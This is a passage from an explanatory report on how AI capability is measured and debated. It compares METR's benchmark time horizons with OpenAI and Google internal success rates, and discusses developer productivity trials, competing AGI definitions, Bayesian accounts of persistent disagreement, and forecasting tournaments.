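The 1 in 100,000 figure is the weak point, because there is no track record to show that the chance isn't 1 in 100 million, which would reduce the expected benefit to less than one life. The person might also make things worse, for example by provoking a backlash or helping a less careful company take the lead. A 0.9 in 100,000 chance of equal harm would reduce the expected benefit from 800 lives to 80. Someone who accepts every argument of this form would also have to give up any certain good for a tiny chance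 of a large enough one.

Acting on a small chance can still be reasonable, as it is when people vote or wear a seat belt. The case for acting is much stronger when evidence supports the estimate. For example, if one in ten past campaigns of 1,000 people changed a law, a member's average share of the credit is about 1 in 10,000. The case is weakest for someone who plans to act alone, because the people who most overestimate their chances are also the most likely to try. Before acting, such a person should find out whether others with the same information agree, and if not, why they have held back.

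## Why do tests and real work give different pictures of the same models?

Observers often judge how capable AI is from different evidence. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, the commentator Richard Hanania writes that people who see AI as a normal technology prefer market indicators, while those who expect unlimited prosperity or destruction listen to people in the industry. When a critic cited METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index against him, Hanania answered with a chart by Ramez Naam, who compares such trends with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. By Naam's figures, the benchmark trends imply that these companies' models can do tasks of roughly six to nine hours with 80% reliability, but the companies' own records show that reliability only on tasks of 9 to 16 minutes.

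### What a success rate is worth

A model fails half the time at a 50% success rate, one time in five at 80%, and one time in a hundred at 99%. How much the failures matter depends on how hard they are to spot. Suppose an AI first tries a task that takes a person four hours. The person then checks the result and, if it is wrong, does the whole task by hand.

| Success rate | Chance that ten unchecked tasks are all right | Human time per task, 30-minute check | Human time per task, 3-hour check |
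|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2.5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 11% | 1.3 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 99% | 90% | 0.5 hours | 3 hours |

Even a model that succeeds only 50% of the time saves an hour and a half per task if its output is quick to check, but it wastes an hour if checking is slow. So a programmer who can run a test and throw away bad code may find such a model very useful, while a company that sends the output straight to customers couldn't use it.

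METR's estimate of about 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview caused alarm online. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected mainly on grounds of reliability, because the estimate was for 50% success, which he considers a low bar. He pointed out that METR's tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%, although some observers thought Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly all of them. He also suspects that much of the recent progress came from connecting models to tools such as code interpreters and automatic checkers. These tools work best in programming and mathematics, so the gains may not carry over to other work.

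METR also publishes a chart for 80% success, and Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, uses it to answer the reliability objection. The times on it are much shorter, but they have grown at a similar rate. Marcus accepts that the two charts have the same general shape, as does Nathan Witkin, a harsher critic of METR, in *Against the METR graph*. If both horizons double every 131 days and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% one, the 80% horizon will reach the 50% horizon's present level in about nine months. If it is only a tenth, as it was for Claude Opus 4.6, it will take about 14 months. On this view, requiring higher reliability delays the arrival of a capability by about a year.

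The reply is weaker at 99% reliability, for which METR publishes no horizon. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours, METR's formula would put the 99% horizon at about 7 minutes if the steepness (β) is 1, and at about 20 seconds if it is 0.6. Neither estimate can be trusted, so Marcus is right that the existing data can't show whether very high reliability is improving at the same pace.

### Getting it right every time

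A model can also fail a task that it has just done correctly, and even when the error rate is low, the chance of at least one failure grows with repeated attempts. A model with a 97% chance of success on each attempt would get five in a row right only about 86% of the time.

IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of spreadsheet and report analysis. Its average score on a single attempt must lie between 62.5%, if it always succeeded on some questions and always failed on the rest, and 91%, if it had the same chance of success on every question. Users can learn to avoid the questions that a model always gets wrong, but if its errors are random, they have to check every answer.

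### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

In November 2026, Naam argued in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that the benchmark charts badly overstate what AI can do in practice. He estimated that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on ECI scores and METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long. He also found that the gap was widening, because the 80% task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

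OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in September, covered January to July. The second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, extended the record to October and gave the success rates in the first two rows of this table. The last two rows come from fitting the type of curve METR uses to those rates, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

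| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success, from the curve | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Task length at 80% success, from the curve | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at which models succeed 50% of the time grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is close to METR's trend. The 80% length hardly changed. The odds of success rose more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success against task length and raised the 50% length much more than the 80% length. If that pattern is real, Marcus's critics can't assume that reliability improves in step with the 50% length.

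But the pattern is sensitive to small changes in the data. If agents had succeeded on 48% of the 2-to-4-hour tasks in October instead of 46%, the same calculation would give an 80% length of 26 minutes. Naam used the full charts, which cover more task lengths, so his estimate should be more reliable than one based on a curve through two points.

Naam's estimate of 16 minutes is also higher than the figure in OpenAI's own data. Researchers sometimes give an AI ambiguous or impossible requests, and the tools it relies on sometimes break, so Naam raised the estimate to allow for failures that weren't the model's fault. Suppose one request in ten is hopeless. A model that succeeds on 80% of the reasonable requests then succeeds on only 72% of all requests. On a curve as flat as October's, reading off the task length at 72% instead of 80% nearly doubles it. If one request in five were hopeless,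 no model could exceed 80% on the raw data. An adjustment is therefore reasonable, but its size depends on the share of hopeless requests, which nobody has measured precisely. Naam says the adjustment doesn't change any of his overall conclusions much, and even a doubling would leave a gap of well over tenfold.

Google's evidence covers only one period, so it can't show a trend. Its chart appeared with the release of Gemini 4 Argon. Google's safety report for that model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant overall acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work with people still involved. That fits Naam's picture better than it fits METR's findings at Anthropic, but the two companies may be in different positions. According to iDNES.cz's *Gemini 4 míří k uživatelům. Uvnitř Googlu ale budí pochybnosti a rozpaky*, which cites Bloomberg, some Google employees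 doubted that the model's excellent test scores matched its real ability, especially in programming.

### Are these the same minutes?

METR and OpenAI both sort tasks by how long they would take a person, but they get those times differently. METR mostly times skilled people who know the field but have never seen the particular code or project. OpenAI used estimates instead of timing people. An AI classifier looked at records of researchers' sessions, judged whether the agent had succeeded, and sorted the tasks by estimated human time.

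The same task can therefore count as long in one system and short in the other. Suppose a researcher could fix a fault in 15 minutes because she wrote the program, while an outside programmer would need two and a half hours, mostly to understand the code. METR would call this a task of two and a half hours. OpenAI's classifier might label it 15 minutes if it estimated the researcher's time. Naam acknowledges the problem and cites an estimate that experts can be up to ten times as fast as the people METR timed. A tenfold correction would turn OpenAI's 16 minutes into 2 hours 40 minutes and reduce the 33-fold gap to about 3.3-fold. But OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, so the right correction could be anywhere from none to tenfold.

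The other side of Naam's comparison is uncertain too. His 33-fold gap implies an 80% horizon of almost 9 hours, and METR has never measured one that long. The 9-hour figure comes from the rule that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. METR's 4-hour estimate for Claude Mythos Preview would give a 15-fold gap, but that model was several months old by October.

The two measures also treat human help differently. METR's agents work alone from full instructions. Researchers at OpenAI can step in, and in the September data over half of the successful 4-to-8-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. The November rates count only work that agents completed on their own. If a researcher corrects an agent after ten minutes and it then does six hours' worth of good work, the task doesn't count as an autonomous success, but the researcher has still saved most of a day.

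This helps explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's definition covers only well-defined tasks, allows human direction, and doesn't specify a success rate.

Another difference is that METR gives every model the same tasks, while researchers choose which tasks to give their agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Suppose agents succeed on 70% of one kind of task and 20% of another. If researchers move from an even split to 80% of the first kind, the overall success rate rises from 45% to 60% with no change in the AI. The success rate could also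 understate improvement, since people who learn to trust an agent may give it harder tasks. OpenAI found that by May 2026 more than 70% of users had asked Codex, its coding agent, for something that would take a person over an hour.

### What makes real tasks harder

Success at OpenAI varied widely with the kind of work. OpenAI reports success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them, and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds 69% for communication, 58% for analysis, and 43% for building research infrastructure. Differences in task length may explain some of this variation. Even so, some of the lowest rates are for software engineering, where benchmark scores have risen so fast.

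METR has long acknowledged that its tasks are tidier than real ones. Witkin quotes its list of differences:

- A computer can score every task, which leaves less room for judgment.
- No task involves other agents to cooperate or compete with.
- Few tasks require the careful use of a limited resource.
- Few tasks punish a single mistake heavily.

Lee adds that in real workplaces it may be unclear what needs doing, the goal may change, and people may disagree afterward about whether the work was good. The tasks' tidiness also limits what a very long horizon can show. METR (2026) notes that a three-year horizon wouldn't settle whether a model could replace an employee entirely or would still need a manager's feedback, because none of METR's tasks involves a back-and-forth with a person.

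A model can score well on tests and still be poor at understanding what someone wants, which is a separate skill. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi, who writes the blog thezvi, describes GPT-6.2 Astra as able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. The model ranks near the top of many benchmarks, yet most of the user feedback he collected was negative. People who post reactions online aren't a random sample, but OpenAI's chief executive also said the company had more work to do on making its models pleasant to work with.

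Infobae reports similar problems at OpenAI, where some researchers think agents lack "research taste" and produce sloppy work that needs close review. TechRadar adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes people then have to fix, so a success rate also depends on how closely someone checks. Researchers who worked on pretraining GPT-6 Astra credited people with every idea they considered central, but for GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, some of them said ideas had emerged in conversation with Codex.

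### Are developers actually faster?

Productivity trials avoid the question of what counts as success on a task by measuring how long people take with and without AI. METR has run the best-known series. In its early-2025 trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks from large open-source projects that they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The tools were mostly based on Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers felt that AI had reduced the time they took by about 20%, but it had increased it by 19%.

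That result is weak evidence about today's models, which are far ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The setting was also hard for AI, because the developers had worked on their projects for about five years on average and could do many jobs faster than they could explain them. But the size of people's error in judging their own speed does carry over.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers, and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both ranges of uncertainty included no effect. METR also doubted the figures because between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated the benefit. The trial is reasonable evidence that AI had stopped slowing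 these developers down by late 2025, but it doesn't reliably show how much AI was helping.

The same problem will get worse if the experiment is repeated, because fewer people will agree to work without AI. In its 2026 staff survey, METR was able to ask about newer tools without taking them away from anyone. But a survey only measures how much faster people feel, and the early-2025 trial showed that people can feel faster when they are actually slower.

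Asking people what they would give up is a slightly better test. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would trade to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. The trade was hypothetical, so they could exaggerate without losing anything. Actual behavior is harder to fake. OpenAI reports that several teams that used to hold office hours for colleagues with technical problems saw attendance fall during 2026, and one has stopped holding them. That suggests agents are solving a kind of problem that used to need a person, but it doesn't show how much they speed up research.

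### Open-world evaluations

An open-world evaluation gives a model one long, real task, such as building a program and getting it published, in the environment where people would normally do it. People study the record of what the model did, so they can see why an attempt failed. They can also accept any good solution, because no computer has to score it. A model that wrote a good program but got stuck on a registration form has a different problem from one that never understood the assignment, although both would fail a benchmark.

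Open-world evaluations can show that benchmarks understate what AI can do, as well as overstate it. Benchmark runs usually have to be short and cheap, whereas a single large project can use far more computing power. Anthropic's eight-day experiment with an operating system was close to an open-world evaluation, though the company was testing its own product.

Real achievements can be informative even when nobody planned them as tests. Zvi, in *AI #196*, reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Claude later helped cut the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. In the same autumn, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of their 2-to-4-hour tasks. The two results are compatible because a proof has to succeed only once, and a program can check every step. A method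 that works one time in a hundred will almost certainly work at least once in 500 independent attempts, but an engineer who needs today's training run to start correctly can't rely on it.

Open-world evaluations are limited because there are few of them. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a project, companies are more likely to publicize the one success in twenty than the nineteen failures. The tests are also hard to repeat, and a little human help can change the result a lot. They are good for showing what is possible and where models get stuck, but they can't give a reliable success rate or a trend.

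### How much each cause explains

Both sides of Naam's comparison use 80% success, so reliability explains none of his 33-fold gap. It matters a lot when someone compares his 16 minutes with a headline horizon at 50% success. The table separates the factors for OpenAI.

| Reason for the difference | How much longer it makes the benchmark figure |
|---|---|
| A 50% success rate instead of 80% | about 4 to 10 times |
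| Human times from outsiders instead of experts | 1 to 10 times |
| Messier tasks, and everything else | about 3 to 33 times |

The last two rows multiply to 33, so the more timing explains, the less remains for messiness. "Everything else" includes the classifier's mistakes, the choice of tasks that researchers delegate, and any error in converting ECI scores to hours. Timing could be the largest cause, but it probably isn't the only one. The poor research judgment that some OpenAI staff describe would be a problem however anyone timed the tasks. OpenAI could narrow the range considerably by timing its own researchers and some outside programmers on a sample of the tasks in its records.

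If AI improves as fast at real work as it does on benchmarks, a remaining gap of 3 to 33 times amounts to a lag of roughly 7 to 22 months at METR's doubling time of 131 days. Todd gives some support for that assumption. When METR rated its tasks for messiness, AI did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate, although none was as messy as original research. Naam's finding of slower growth at OpenAI is evidence against the assumption. But it covers only five months, during which researchers may have changed what they asked the agents to do, so it is too early to say whether the lag between real work and benchmarks is constant or growing.

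## Why can careful people draw different conclusions from the same data?

Observers can agree on every measurement of a model and still disagree about how far AI has come. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, thought it reasonable to feel that the era of artificial general intelligence (AGI) had begun. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, was sure that Astra would fail at some trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, the Information Age article that collected these reactions, also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" while suggesting that it was "sort of" here.

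### Where is the finish line?

Some of this disagreement is about how to define artificial general intelligence (AGI). In early 2026, before Astra came out, Todd concluded in *Do we already have AGI?* that no model yet met the most prominent definitions. But Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports that in February four academics, including the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, argued in *Nature* that AI already had general intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) measures AGI as a percentage score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the definition behind a series of puzzle tests.

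| Source of the definition | What counts as AGI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work | "Clearly" not met in early 2026, according to Todd |
| Google DeepMind researchers | At least the level of the median skilled adult on a wide range of non-physical tasks | Not met in early 2026, according to Todd |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
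| ARC Prize | The ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | ARC Prize does not claim that GPT-6 Astra meets it |
| Chen and his coauthors | Broad and deep ability, on the kind of evidence we accept from other people | Already met in early 2026 |

People can disagree even about what a single definition implies. Todd reports that AI has reached "emerging AGI", a lower level in the DeepMind framework, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarizes the same framework as placing current systems below any level of genuine AGI.

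Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten areas of ability from a leading theory of human intelligence and gave each a weight of 10%. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. The total depends heavily on the equal weights, which the researchers chose to reward breadth. GPT-5 scored 36 of 40 points, or 90%, in knowledge, language, mathematics and reasoning, but 21 of 60, or 35%, in the other six areas, which cover memory, vision, hearing and speed. An observer who cares mostly about scientific research could call GPT-5 nearly complete, while one who wants an assistant that learns on the job could call it barely started. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, so 57% is not a current score.

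Thirty-three people wrote the paper, including Yoshua Bengio, who warns of catastrophic risks from AI, and Gary Marcus, who has long argued that its abilities are overrated. So people who disagree about a great deal can still agree on the goal against which to measure AI's progress.

Conclusions can also depend on how someone runs the test. In ARC Prize's puzzles, a player has to work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game. Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. With that software and at its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the typical successful person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. ARC Prize still doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

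Chen and his coauthors argue that an AI need not learn as efficiently as a person, because a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took a single year. They judge AI as we judge other people, by accumulating evidence from conversation and problem-solving, and they accept that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes their three tiers of evidence, from lowest to highest: adequate conversation; expert performance, such as winning gold medals in academic olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and his coauthors think the best language models have reached the first two, and few people ever reach the third.

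Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that this lowers the original standard, which was flexible competence in unfamiliar situations. They also object that the same answer can come from a very different process. In one comparison, language models often gave news outlets the same reliability ratings as people did, but the models were confident in unclear cases where people held back. They also discounted AI's mathematical results as mainly a recombination of known techniques, sometimes on obscure problems. That argument is weaker now that Claude has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as Zvi reports in *AI #196*.

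The philosopher Tim Maudlin went further in the comments on Daily Nous. He argued that a large enough table of stored answers could in principle pass any typed test, and that nobody would call the table intelligent. No score could settle this objection, because the table and a genuine thinker would score the same. The objection matters a great deal for deciding whether AI thinks, but very little for most risk assessments. A criminal could use working instructions for breaking into a bank whether they came from such a table or from a thinker.

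### The same evidence with different starting points

A definition can't settle disputes about causes, such as whether AI is speeding up AI research. People start with different degrees of belief, and they trust the measurements to different extents. Bayes' rule describes how a perfectly consistent person would combine the two:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

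The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. In an invented example, the slope of a capability index doubles. The probability of this is 0.8 if AI is speeding up its own research and 0.2 if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Someone who had put the chance that AI is speeding up its own research at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, now has odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who started at 10%, or 1 to 9, now has odds of 4 to 9, or 31%.

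Another observer starts at 50% but doubts the index. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it responds to other things, such as a changing mix of tests. In that case, the slope would double with probability 0.6 whether or not AI was speeding up research. She therefore gives the doubling a probability of 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64 if there is a speed-up and 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52 if there isn't, so her likelihood ratio is only 1.23.

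| Belief before | Chance that the index responds to other things | Belief after |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 80% |
| 10% | 0% | 31% |
| 50% | 80% | 55% |
| 10% | 80% | 12% |

All four people have reasoned correctly from the same chart. The two who ended at 31% and 55% are both still unsure, but the one who started at 10% would need more results of the same kind to be persuaded, while the one who doubts the index would need results from a different measure. The argument over Anthropic's AECI scores involves both kinds of doubt.

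Ajeya Cotra, writing on Planned Obsolescence, expects that people will never agree on subtle questions about priors (their beliefs before the evidence), but thinks science can show where the very large likelihood ratios are. With a ratio of 100, people who started at 50% and 10% would end up at 99% and 92%, so their different starting points would hardly matter. But few measurements of AI are anywhere near that strong.

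### Why talking doesn't always help

According to a theorem in *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976), honest discussion should end such disagreements. If two people have the same prior, and their current probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal, even if they are based on quite different information. Common knowledge means that both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

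In Aumann's example, two people start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each sees one toss. The one who sees heads then puts the chance of heads on the next toss at 2/3, and the one who sees tails puts it at 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If each had seen several tosses without knowing how many the other had seen, they might need to exchange estimates more than once, but they would still end up agreeing.

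The theorem doesn't require anyone to share evidence, so in principle METR's staff could persuade outsiders by stating their probability, without revealing what Anthropic redacted. This fails in practice because outsiders may have different priors. The proof also assumes that both people reason perfectly and that each knows the other does. Most observers of AI believe that at least some of those who disagree with them have made a mistake or have something to gain. Aumann noted that people who respect one another often disagree. This could be evidence that their priors differ, but he thought each might instead suspect the other of a systematic error.

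The same observation can even move two rational people's beliefs in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, used Bayesian networks to work out when this can happen. Suppose a model makes a surprising jump on a famous test. Ann trusts the test, and gives a jump a probability of 0.75 if AI is advancing fast and 0.25 if it isn't. Ben suspects that companies tune their models for famous tests mainly when real progress is slow, so he gives a jump a probability of 0.3 if AI is advancing fast and 0.6 if it isn't. If Ann was 60% confident of fast progress before the jump, her confidence should rise to 82%. If Ben was 40% confident, his should fall to 25%. In simulations for the earlier *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, such divergence was fairly common among the Bayesian networks tested, but that doesn't show how often it explains real disputes.

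If the jump doesn't happen, the same figures require Ben to raise his confidence in fast progress from 40% to 54%. The average of his possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely he thinks each outcome is, has to equal his present belief. Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that standard Bayesian models therefore can't justify polarization that people can predict, though he argues that a broader account of rationality can. A commentator who becomes more skeptical after every result, strong or weak, is not reasoning as Ben does.

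*Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) showed that people may continue to disagree however much data they see, if they are even slightly unsure how the hypothesis and the data are connected.

In a simplified example, Ann and Ben both start out 50% confident that AI is speeding up research. Both are almost certain that an index would jump in 80% of years if it were, and in 20% if it weren't. After many years, they find that it jumps in 60%. Ann had allowed a 9 in 10,000 chance of a 60% rate if AI was speeding up research and a 1 in 10,000 chance if it wasn't, so she ends up 90% confident that it is. Ben had allowed the same chances the other way round, so he ends up at 10%. Only the ratio between each person's two chances matters, so making all these chances a thousand times smaller would change neither conclusion. More years of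 data wouldn't settle their disagreement, because they already agree that the rate is 60%. They would need evidence about why the index jumps.

### Feedback or bottlenecks?

Different views about how AI progress works lead to different expectations. One influential view appears in *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI first takes over coding at an AI company, then the rest of its research, and each new system helps to build a better one. Todd lists the group's later milestones, including an AI that could replace a company's entire software engineering staff, one that could fully automate AI research, and one at least as good as the top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Hastings-Woodhouse explains in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* that the research step matters so much because a company that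 automated its own research might soon get past any remaining obstacles, even if its AI was still poor at many other jobs.

The main rival view is "AI as Normal Technology", which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out in the same month. They expect AI to transform society, but gradually, as electricity did. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), an essay on their site, restates the reason. Before a new capability affects the economy, someone has to build products, companies have to change how they work, and everybody has to deal with regulation. Each step takes time, however good the model is.

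Research can have bottlenecks too, such as waiting for experiments to run. In the table, the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each new generation halves the time for the work that AI can speed up. The right-hand column assumes that four months of experiments never get shorter.

| Generation | All the work speeds up | Four months never shrink |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months |
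| 2 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 6 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 5 months |
| 5 | 0.75 months | 4.5 months |

With no bottleneck, any number of generations would fit into two years. This arithmetic is behind talk of an "intelligence explosion", although nothing real could improve without limit. With the bottleneck, progress never exceeds three times its original pace. At the second generation, the two columns show speed-ups of 2 and 1.5, and METR's plausible range for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3, includes both. A measured acceleration is therefore weak evidence about whether an explosion will follow. Measurements of what is holding research back would be more informative. The bottleneck view would gain a lot of support if experiments kept taking four months while the rest of the work took less time, and the feedback view would gain as much if AI made the experiments shorter or unnecessary.

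The two camps are also partly answering different questions. *AI 2027* describes a feedback loop inside an AI company, whose staff can adopt a new model on the day it works. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about jobs concerns the rest of the economy, where adoption is slower. Both could be right for a while, with research accelerating sharply while employment figures look ordinary. They would conflict from the point where *AI 2027* predicts that AI will act in the world faster than Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions would allow.

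Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be adopted slowly, but they don't treat that as a reason to dismiss misuse, since a criminal can use AI without first reorganizing a company. They think the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and they prefer strengthening defenses throughout society to restricting what companies may release. Their essay replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts their argument about jobs but not the one about safety.

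The two groups agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. In a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* in late 2025, members of both wrote that AI would behave like a normal technology until a strong form of AGI existed, but that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intend), that transparency was valuable, and that governments should watch for secret, runaway AI research. Much of their disagreement is therefore about whether strong AGI is near.

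Narayanan and Kapoor have also accepted some evidence that supports the opposing view. In May 2026 Google announced that AI agents had built an operating system for about $900 from a single instruction. In *Did Google's AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) objected that the instruction had grown to thousands of lines and that Google had released neither the code nor the records of the run. Even so, they counted the project as further evidence that agents can do certain kinds of work for very long periods with little or no help.

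People also disagree about what a superhuman AI could build. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), JS Denain and Anson Ho argue that forecasts of advanced nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft often describe how capable AI will become without analyzing how hard those things are to make. They propose stating the AI's assumed ability and then working through the engineering, which could at least separate disagreements about AI from disagreements about physics.

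### How much does bias explain?

In his paper, Aumann reports a suggestion from the psychologist Amos Tversky that people may ignore information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. The evidence for particular biases in the AI debate is uneven, which is a reason to be cautious about explaining an opponent's view this way.

The best-documented of these biases is a tendency to underestimate exponential growth. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend an exponentially growing series by intuition. Often about two-thirds of them gave answers below 10% of the correct value, and explaining exponential growth to them didn't help. This is strong evidence about unaided guesses, and it may explain why rapid AI progress keeps surprising the public. It explains disputes among specialists much less well, since they use logarithmic charts and fit the line by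 computer. Specialists may make the opposite mistake and extend an exponential trend past the point where it stops.

Another alleged bias is deciding, each time a machine succeeds at a task, that the task never required intelligence. Chess is the usual example. The historical record suggests such a bias, but people can also change their minds for good reason, because a machine's success can show that a task was easier than it looked. In an experiment published in 2023, Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin found that people who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human qualities as more essential to being human. This supports the idea that people react defensively, though the experiment was about human nature rather than definitions of intelligence.

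People on both sides of the debate have been accused of changing the standard for AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues accuse some advocates of lowering it as commercial incentives grew. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus of raising it. Marcus helped write the percentage definition, but answered Huang's claim with a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which seemed to Forrester more like superintelligence. ARC Prize changes its tests openly, and said when it launched the latest one that a perfect score would not prove AGI, which is easier to trust than the same statement made after the results are known.

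Some people have a financial reason to prefer one answer. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors, with 400,000 more to come. Walsh suggests that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. Doubters and safety groups also have incentives. A commentator known for doubting AI would be embarrassed if it succeeded, and a safety group may find it easier to raise money when the danger seems close. People in any of these groups may also hesitate to contradict their friends. These suspicions are reasonable, but they don't show how much the incentives have changed anyone's judgment.

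Experiments outside AI suggest that a personal stake can strongly bias people's judgment even when they are trying to be accurate. In a 1995 study, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people the same documents from a lawsuit over a road accident and paid them for correctly predicting the judge's award. Those assigned to the plaintiff's side predicted higher awards than those on the defendant's side. The gap was more than twice as large when they knew their side before reading the documents, which suggests that their role affected how they interpreted the evidence. These results can't show whose reading of the AI evidence is biased, or by how much.

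The Bayesian approach suggests how to weigh statements from people with a stake in the question. If Huang would have announced AGI in September whether or not it had arrived, his announcement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's mind in either direction. A statement that goes against the speaker's past position is stronger evidence. Marcus had criticized language models for years, but in the forum discussion *On Progress Toward AGI*, gleem quotes him as writing that multiple reports suggest Astra is "a genuine advance". Even this admission wasn't entirely against his interest, because he also saw Astra's use of symbolic models as a vindication of his long-standing ideas.

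## Who has forecast AI progress well, and does evidence bring forecasters together?

The most systematic record of AI forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which runs tournaments and surveys. Participants give probabilities for events that someone can later check. Some are experts on the subject, and others are superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on questions that resolve within about two years.

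### The 2022 tournament

FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They could earn bonuses for persuading others and for predicting what other participants would say.

The bonuses had little effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

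Some participants blamed the format, which made them discuss hard questions in written comments and sometimes wait more than a week for a reply. The mix of people may also have mattered. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in these risks. And 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

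The wording of a question can matter even more. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when FRI asked for odds instead of percentages. An FRI employee expected a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities.

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

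| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
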